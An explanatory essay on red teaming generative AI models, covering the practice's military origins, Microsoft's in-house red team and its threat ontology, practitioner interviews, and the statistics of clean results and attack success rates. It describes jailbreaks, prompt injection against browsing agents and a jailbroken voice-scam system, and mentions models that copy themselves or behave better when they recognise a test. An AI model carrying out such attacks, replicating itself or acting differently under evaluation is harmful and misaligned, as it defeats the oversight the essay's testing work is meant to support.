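# Red teaming generative AI models: what adversarial testing finds and what it cannot prove

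## What red teaming a generative AI model means

Red teaming is the practice of attacking something, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Red teaming one means trying to make it behave harmfully or break its rules, so that someone can fix or report the weakness. The tester may play a criminal looking for instructions or an ordinary user who asks a careless question.

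Red teaming of generative AI models spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2024 every major developer claimed to do some form of it, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom's staff also found no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it takes or what it is good for. Some of that confusion comes from the name, which is much older than generative AI.

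### From war games to prompts

In the early nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of these colours to that game. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union.

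The military used the term "red team" broadly. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, along with people who play the enemy. Organisations set up all of these to challenge their own plans and assumptions.

The task force also collected failures. In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its plan for the battle of Midway, and the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside umpires' rulings that went against the Japanese side. During the game someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and the answer was vague. The exercise had exposed a flaw in the plan, but nobody acted on it, and American carriers did appear on the flank in the battle.

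Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to test classified systems. A modern cyber red team agrees rules of engagement with the organisation it will attack, covering scope, permitted methods and reporting. It works from a threat model, a description of who the adversary is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. It then pursues a defined objective by whatever route such an adversary would take, such as exploiting a flaw in a server or tricking an employee over the phone.

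AI developers borrowed the name but dropped much of this. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. It defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as an organised attempt to test an AI system for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The AI definition doesn't mention an adversary or an organisation under attack.

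In practice, red teaming a generative AI model often consists of typing prompts. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed this out after a public contest in August 2023 at which thousands of people signed up to attack eight chatbots. The contest gave the impression that AI red teaming mainly means writing prompts that get past a model's restrictions, and some experts thought this was more like stress testing software than like a cyber red team's work. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, considered it closer to penetration testing, which checks a system's security but is narrower than emulating a whole attack.

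AI red teamers and cyber red teamers have had little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or planning with the host before the attack, and no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published research, and company teams may well plan more carefully than the literature suggests.

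Official definitions of red teaming differ. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required "adversarial methods" and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as examples of flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of safety and security. That definition excludes testing by a company's own staff, although most of what companies publish as red teaming was done by their staff or commissioned by them.

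### What testers look for

AI red teaming is narrower in method than cybersecurity red teaming, but it covers a wider range of harms. A cyber red team mostly worries about damage to the organisation that hired it, while an AI red team also worries about harm to users and to people who never use the product. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, several participants said that finding harmful content early is what distinguishes red teaming generative models, and one compared the job to that of an internet content moderator. Participants from outsourcing firms described red teaming more traditionally, as simulated attacks aimed at technical risks.

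Between them, developers and regulators name these targets:

- Help with serious crimes, such as cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Hateful or sexual content, and content that encourages self-harm. UK law makes it an offence to create child sexual abuse material even in a test, so, as Ofcom points out, firms cannot directly red team for one of the worst outputs a model could produce.
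- Leaked data, including personal details that a model memorised in training and private documents that a product can reach.
- Bias, for instance worse advice or harsher judgments for one group of people.
- Security holes that would let an outsider take control of the product or steal the model.
- Dangerous capabilities. Several developers told GAO that they test for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.
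- Harmful actions by agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps rather than only answering. Here the software itself may be the adversary, and Sinha and colleagues compare the problem to that of a disloyal employee.

Some of these questions are about what a model can do. Others are about its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, input and output filters, and account suspensions meant to stop it from giving harmful help. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop of testers and officials, noted that people use "red teaming" for both kinds of question, and that this muddles the results. A model may fail to give dangerous instructions because a safeguard worked, or because it could not have produced them anyway. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards also attack an unguarded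 version of the same model, which would distinguish these cases.

### A loan model and a chatbot

Developers of older kinds of AI managed for years with little red teaming because they could measure a model's mistakes with ordinary tests. For example, a lender with a model that predicts which borrowers will default can hold back some past loans during training, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. This works because every application has the same fields and every past loan has a right answer, since the borrower either repaid or did not. If next year's applicants resemble last year's, the count is a fair forecast of how the model will perform.

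*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports attacks on models that predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans. It scores each model by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.904 on clean data. After two kinds of attack, which altered only fields the researchers treated as changeable, it scored 0.862, and the number of defaults it predicted fell from about 17,230 to about 15,950. The researchers could measure this damage because the true outcome of every loan was on file.

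A chatbot's developer has very little of this. Users can type anything, in many languages, and continue for as long as they like. The same question can get different answers because developers usually build in some random variation. People find uses that nobody listed. Many requests, such as for a letter of condolence or an opinion on a disputed war, have no single correct answer to check against.

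The number of possible inputs is part of the difficulty, but a smaller part than it seems. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of twenty words. But a loan form with twenty fields and ten possible values in each allows 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and no lender tests more than a tiny fraction of them. Lenders can still test usefully because past applicants are a reasonable sample of future ones, and the lender knows whether they repaid. Nobody has a comparable sample before a chatbot's release. After release, some of the users who matter most for safety will choose inputs because they are unusual.

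Red teamers also search for failures, adapting as they go. A tester who gets a slightly odd reply can follow it up, change the approach and push where the model seems weak. Ofcom counts this ability to adapt among the method's main advantages over fixed tests. It matters more because nobody can identify a model's failures by reading its code, and adversarial search is one of the few ways to find failures that nobody thought to specify. Sinha and colleagues observe that AI models routinely fail in ways people did not predict, and that these failures are often hard to explain even after they happen.

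Still, the difference is one of degree. Traditional models face attackers too. NIST (2025) lists well-known cases in which altered images led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. Spring and Bawa extend the argument to software in general, citing the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths. The fault depended on the order in which operations happened to run, and faults of that type are hard to reproduce. They conclude that AI testing belongs within the established discipline of software testing.

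Unpredictable software is nothing new, but people disagree about what counts as failure in a chatbot, whereas everyone agrees that a radiotherapy machine should not deliver an overdose. NIST's classification of attacks points to another difference, because it has a category for misuse under generative AI but none under predictive AI. An attack on a loan model makes the model wrong, whereas a successful jailbreak may make a chatbot give a correct and useful answer that its developer wanted withheld. That fault would not show up in an error rate on held-out data.

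### Model, product and setting

The target of the attack also varies. It can be the model, which is the trained network alone. It can be the product a company ships, which combines the model with its filters, standing instructions, connected databases and account rules. It can also be the system in its social setting, including the people who use the product, the institution that adopted it and anyone affected by the results.

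Suppose a school buys a homework chatbot. Testers get the bare model to write sexual content, but the product's filter catches all of it. Testers of the full product find that it leaks pupils' records through a database the first group never saw. In the classroom, pupils trust the chatbot's wrong answers over their teacher's, a harm that involves no attack and that neither group looked for. None of these findings could have been inferred from the others. Sinha and colleagues make the general point, drawn from systems engineering, that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

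Most AI red teaming tests the model itself. Majumdar and his co-authors think this practice has lost sight of red teaming's original purpose. They want red teams involved from the time a system is proposed, when it is still possible to ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Teams focus on the model for practical reasons, since testers have limited time and a flaw in one model may reappear in every product built on it. Some companies do both kinds of testing. In 2023, CSET named Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as companies that described red teaming that went beyond prompts.

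The choice of level limits what a team can conclude from a result. A common worry is that a chatbot will give a cyberattacker uplift, meaning that the attacker performs better with the AI than with the other resources they would have had. CSET explains that uplift depends partly on the attacker's skill and partly on the network under attack. A team testing only the model can imitate the attacker to some extent, but it learns nothing about the network.

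### What a finding proves

Red teaming can show that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. The claim "this model never helps with a serious crime" covers every possible input, so one transcript of the model helping with such a crime refutes it. Ten thousand failed attacks do not prove the claim, because the next one might succeed. They may support a weaker, statistical claim if the testers chose their attacks in a way that allows statistical inference.

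Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. NIST reports that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so a new kind of attack may defeat them. CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot, since an update to the model, a change in its safeguards or a different group of testers could alter the outcome. Yet when a company announces that it will red team a model for safety, people tend to take this as a promise that the model will be safe.

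A successful attack proves only that a particular input produced a particular output from one version of a system under the test conditions. It does not show how often ordinary users would encounter the same output, or whether the attacker gained anything. Sinha and colleagues cite the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether a web search would have turned up the same material. Calling an attack successful also requires a prior decision about what counts as a harmful output, and when a developer runs the exercise, the developer usually makes that decision.

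### Other ways of testing

Several other methods answer questions that red teaming leaves open. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, scored the same way for every model, so it allows comparisons that attacks tailored to a particular model do not. An early version of the *AI Safety* benchmark from the industry group MLCommons had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Field testing means observing ordinary people using a system for their own or realistic purposes, without asking them to attack it, and can show which problems occur in normal use. A controlled trial randomly assigns people to do a task with or without the AI and compares their performance, so it measures uplift directly. An audit checks a developer's systems, records or claims against stated criteria, and it counts as third-party assessment only if the auditor is neither the developer nor under the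 developer's direction.

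## How a developer's own red team works: Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. The team later began testing generative AI too. Its January 2025 paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 80 operations, or testing projects, between 2021 and October 2024. Some of the products were models that customers use through Microsoft's cloud, and others were applications that connect a model to other software, such as the company's Copilot assistants.

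The paper explains the team's method and illustrates it with five case studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many weaknesses they found or what share Microsoft fixed. Their account is therefore good evidence of how an in-house team works and what it can find, but weak evidence of how much safer the products became.

### Choosing what to test

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the central red team tests the models and products that the company designates as high risk, and it is independent of the teams that build them. For other products, the builders generally do the manual red teaming themselves, and Microsoft reviews it before launch.

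The central team carried out 67 operations in 2024, as the technology news site DIGIT reported, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures cover different periods, and one operation can include several products, but they suggest that the central team tests only a small minority of releases.

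For each product, the team decides which failures would matter most, then works backwards from the possible harm to the ways someone could cause it. Which failures matter depends partly on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only basic chemistry knowledge may not need testing for help with chemical weapons. The same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where an error could do far more damage.

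Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls for a model of each risk to guide red teaming of the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. The company also uses open-ended red teaming to look for risks not yet on its list.

### Writing the threat model

The team describes each attack or failure under five headings. It calls this fixed vocabulary an ontology.

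- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person whom the tester imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the methods at each stage, and the steps that someone else would need to reproduce it.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the failure possible.
- Impact: the harm that could follow, such as stolen data or hateful text.

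Where possible, the team takes its names for tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks on computer systems and AI systems. The scheme includes an adversary, which NIST's definition of AI red teaming leaves out. It also covers people who run into a failure by accident.

Two of the case studies show how differently the same five headings can work out.

| | A video service | A chatbot |
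|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot based on a language model |
| Actor | An attacker | A user in distress |
| Procedure | Examine the service, then upload a specially made file | Hold a variety of long conversations in the user's role |
| Weakness | An outdated video component | Inadequate safety training |
| Possible impact | Access to internal systems | Harm to the user's mental health |

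The video service relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. That version had a well-known type of flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests to internal machines. The AI model played no part in the flaw, so a team that only typed prompts would have missed it. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Anyone with the steps of the original attack could repeat them to check whether the repair worked.

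In the chatbot case, testers played several people, including one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. They didn't need to attack the chatbot, but its replies were hard to judge. The team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that would give testers realistic scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and a list of possible harms by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbots replied or whether anyone changed the replies. A tester acting out distress can recognise an alarming reply, but cannot learn from the exercise how a person in real distress would take it.

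### Probing by hand and by machine

Academic researchers have put much of their effort into attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most damaging input. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well, and sometimes better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade an AI phishing detector, which looks for fraudulent pages that imitate real ones. The attackers used simple tricks that drew on their knowledge of the field. A red team that tries only sophisticated attacks may miss the ones that criminals are most likely to use.

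Testing by hand is slow, and the team could not keep up with the number of new products, so it developed PyRIT, a free software tool that Microsoft released in February 2024. PyRIT can take a tester's prompt, generate many variations, send them to the product and score the replies. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so sending it repeatedly also helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs.

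Microsoft follows red teaming with a separate stage called systematic measurement. One AI model plays an adversarial user in conversations with the product, and another labels each conversation according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare these labels with human ones and revise the instructions where the labels differ. Microsoft regards red teaming mainly as a way to identify risks and systematic measurement as a way to evaluate them.

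Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, the team turned to human specialists. Even a consistent judge can give misleading results if it scores the wrong thing, and Microsoft acknowledges that its own researchers have found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics.

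Testing across languages and cultures also requires human judgement. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although developers had trained these behaviours only in English. All four languages have plenty of text to train on, so the result may not hold for languages with much less. A translated test can also miss content that is harmful only in a particular political or cultural setting.

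### Why a benchmark cannot replace the red team

A benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When language models became more persuasive, the red team wanted to know whether a criminal could use one to automate scams. It connected a jailbroken model to speech software to produce a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This showed that the danger deserved attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a trial with real people, so the exercise did not show how many would fall for the scam or whether the system would outperform a human caller.

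At Microsoft, teams other than the red team run the safety benchmarks, which remain useful for comparing models. A red team's discovery can become a new benchmark once someone works out how to score it.

Scoring is often the hard part. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harms to people are widespread in generative AI but harder to measure than security flaws. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge its severity. When a prompt produces a hateful reply, the team may not know how likely that reply was, why the model gave it or which other prompts would produce similar ones. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

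The team's test for gender bias in an image generator came closer to a measurement. Testers wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Suppose 40 of the 50 images showed the secretary as a woman. The 95% confidence interval for that prompt would run from about 67% to 89%, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the imbalance. But the result would apply only to that prompt, and someone would still have to choose a standard of comparison, such as an even split or the actual share of secretaries who are women.

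This test imitated an average user rather than an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an adversary works to extract it. They think most AI safety research neglects such accidents because researchers assume hostile intent.

### Fixing and testing again

The red team identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams. A fix can create new problems, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 language models.

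Microsoft gives a more recent example in its account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025. Testers first tried the model without any external filters, and it produced some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, tried the company's own collection of adversarial prompts, and added detectors for cases the filters missed. Next, they ran a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, the team noticed that the model could add children to a scene when the prompt only implied them. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that this would block some harmless images.

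The model's successor, MAI-Image-2, started with the same safeguards, and staff reviewed more than 2,000 of its images by hand. Microsoft says very few were potentially harmful and that these were ambiguous. It doesn't publish failure rates for each stage, so outsiders can't calculate how much each repair helped.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work to end. They cite theoretical research which found that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such a prompt harder to find. The practical goal, borrowed from cybersecurity, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Buffer overflows, a kind of memory error, were a serious security problem in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated them but greatly reduced the danger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues hope the same will happen with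 today's attacks on language models.

### The case for testing in-house

A developer can test a product months before anyone else has it, when a failure harms nobody and the design can still change. If the developer doesn't look for an open-ended model's failures before release, users or criminals may find them first.

The developer also knows more about the system. Its testers can learn which components a product contains and which databases it can access. They can compare results with and without safeguards, as CSET recommends and as Microsoft did with MAI-Image-1, which outsiders can rarely do. Finally, the developer can fix what it finds. An outsider who reported the outdated FFmpeg component would have had to rely on Microsoft to replace it.

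A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. External researchers, rather than Microsoft, discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in a central audit log. Microsoft then analysed more than 90 million log entries from another set of records to see who might have been affected, which nobody outside the company could have done. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the logging.

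These advantages are only potential. A developer gains little from early access if it tests late, and little from its power to fix a product if managers don't want to hear that it needs fixing.

### What red teamers say about their employers

*Organization Matters* describes how this can go wrong. Researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat and asked them to suggest others. The researchers revised their questions after two pilot interviews, and the remaining 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes. The group included companies' own testers and engineers, two people from outsourcing firms and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

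A small group recruited in this way can reveal problems and how they arise, but not how common they are. The study also does not show that Microsoft has the same problems. One participant thought that market leaders such as Microsoft had the freedom to emphasise security, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

Participants complained most often about timing. Eleven said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. A serious finding at that stage can mean an expensive redesign and a late launch. One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to save trouble later.

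Another tester worked on weather prediction software. His team paused the system's sensors and generated false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the fake reports might make good social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another case the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the reviewing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Automation helped less than it did at Microsoft. Eleven of the 15 people in the main study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

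Some companies limited the search from the start. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said that her employer aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst. Few participants used research on real users, and participants gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting.

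According to one participant, testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training, which is where the defenders expect them to look. This counts against in-house testing because, although knowing the system makes some faults easier to find, it draws attention away from others. Microsoft's central team may avoid part of this problem because it doesn't belong to any product team. The problem is likely to be greater for the many products whose builders test their own work.

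The researchers recommend that red teaming begin at the design stage, before a company has spent heavily on a particular approach, and that testers work with users and other outsiders.

### The External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a formal attempt to bring in outsiders. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* concedes that no single internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires.

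Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university research groups on six continents, with no conditions on what they study, and is building a network of specialists who will do red teaming themselves in areas that its own staff may not fully cover. Microsoft already used outside testers. In the year before its 2026 transparency report, it worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialised in severe risks such as biological weapons.

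The grants are small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU's Alignment Research Group received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If all 18 groups received that much, the total would be $450,000. The money is unrestricted, so the groups can pursue questions that a product team might find inconvenient, but none of them has to test a Microsoft product.

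The network of specialists could do more to address the obstacles the interviews revealed. A doctor or a native speaker of a neglected language may recognise harms that Microsoft's staff would miss, and someone who didn't help build a product is less likely to share its builders' assumptions. But the announcement doesn't specify how early the specialists would join a project, whether they could publish their findings or what Microsoft would have to do in response. They would work as an extension of the company's own red team, so their tests would not be an independent audit. Microsoft would still decide whether to delay a launch if they found a serious flaw shortly beforehand.

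## What the numbers prove: clean results and attack success rates

Unlike Microsoft's red team, many developers publish failure rates from their tests. Some report a clean result, meaning that the model produced nothing harmful across a whole set of test prompts. Others report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a human or automated judge scores as successful. Neither number measures how safe a model is, because the arithmetic supports only narrower conclusions.

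### A clean result on 520 prompts

AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a test of this size to work out what a clean result can establish.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 requests. The developer wants to know the model's harm rate, p, which is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated population of uses, produces a harmful output. A single prompt causes no harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all cause no harm with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

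A model with a harm rate of 1% has about a 0.5% chance (0.99<sup>520</sup>) of a clean result on 520 prompts. A developer who gets a clean result can therefore be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%. But a model that does harm once in 1,000 uses would pass the same test 59% of the time.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the harm rate p that would give a clean result in n trials only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts with no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%, or roughly one harmful output in 174 uses.

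The rule comes from medicine, where doctors face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has suffered a particular side effect. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

The rule of three gives a limit, but a company or regulator deciding on a release may also want to know how much the result should change its mind. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptably safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

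Suppose reviewers think a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. After 138 clean prompts the odds have halved, and after 458 they have fallen tenfold. After a clean 520-prompt test, the reviewers should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%, down from 50%.

If the choice is instead between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77, which lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts. For a harm that is ten times rarer, a test needs about ten times as many prompts to provide the same evidence.

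The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, they must fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1% and a safe model's is 0.5%, and about 92,000 if the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

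Kaur concludes that a clean result can be strong evidence about common harms but is almost no evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. She thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have gone too far.

A single failure can count in a model's favour. If the harm rate were 1%, testers would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so finding only one is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%. At a harm rate of about 1 in 750, one failure in 520 prompts counts against the model as much as a clean result would count in its favour. For rarer harms, the failure carries more weight than the clean result would.

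Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, and she does not claim to know how often any real model would help with something like a serious crime.

### Rare harms across a billion uses

If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a common medicine in one out of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 520 typical conversations would almost certainly miss the problem. Yet over a billion conversations, it would give the dangerous advice about 10,000 times.

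The table uses Kaur's calculations for the test and multiplies each harm rate by a billion.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts give a clean result | Clean prompts needed for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Expected harmful outputs in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 10,000 |

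Kaur takes 100,000 as an illustrative limit on the number of independent trials a developer could run. Even with that many, a clean result could not halve the odds for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that may be this rare, she recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

A small test can reveal more if it estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, including for prompts that had looked safe when tried once. They took the ten riskiest prompts in a test, measured how quickly the risk rose among them, and extended that trend to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten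 of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a clean result alone would give no forecast. The method works only if the trend continues beyond the test and real prompts come from the same population as test prompts. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful harmful answer. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model's replies.

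### When the red team adapts

Red teamers adapt, so a prompt-by-prompt count describes their work poorly. Kaur extends her argument to them by asking how often a given team would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptably safe one. A failed attack is evidence that a model is acceptably safe only if the team would have succeeded more often against the unsafe model.

If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A single failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

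Another team might break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Its attack success rate against unsafe models is as high as the first team's, but a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Five failed campaigns by this team would provide less evidence than one by the first. A team's failure would provide no evidence if it would break both kinds of model equally often, or if it were too weak to break either.

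These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. A developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe, such as one without safeguards. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers broke them. The success rate against safe models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptably safe. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make a failed campaign look more informative than it was.

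An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires a different tester, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing learned in the first.

### Similar prompts and searching adversaries

The formula (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> assumes the trials are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of near-paraphrases, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

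The choice of what to count also affects a clean result that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The company tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. With the company's strongest safeguards on, the agent resisted all ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. If each of the 1,290 attempts counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate. But attempts in the same scenario have a lot in common, so counting scenarios is safer. That gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed.

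The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. They may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

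Results may not carry over even to another use of the same model, however many attempts the test covered. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

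A determined adversary violates both assumptions. If a model fails on only one in every ten million possible prompts, someone sampling prompts at random will almost never see it fail. But an attacker changes their approach after each refusal, and once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse and share it. The harm rate for people who have that prompt may be close to 100%.

Anthropic warns that testing a model only against a fixed set of attacks may give a false sense of security. In tests by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each model, and nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after the model refused.

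### When attack success rates can be compared

When a red team finds failures, the developer often reports them as an attack success rate and compares it with an earlier model's or a competitor's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of this kind are often not meaningful.

An estimate is the number a study produces, and an estimand is the quantity the researchers want to know. In a drug trial, the estimate might be the share of participants who survived for three years. The estimand is the probability that a patient in the wider population would survive that long with the drug.

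In red teaming, the attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack would succeed under stated conditions. Defining this estimand requires a precise rule for what counts as success, a population of harmful goals that attackers might pursue, and a threat model that includes the number of tries. Many studies report a percentage without specifying all three.

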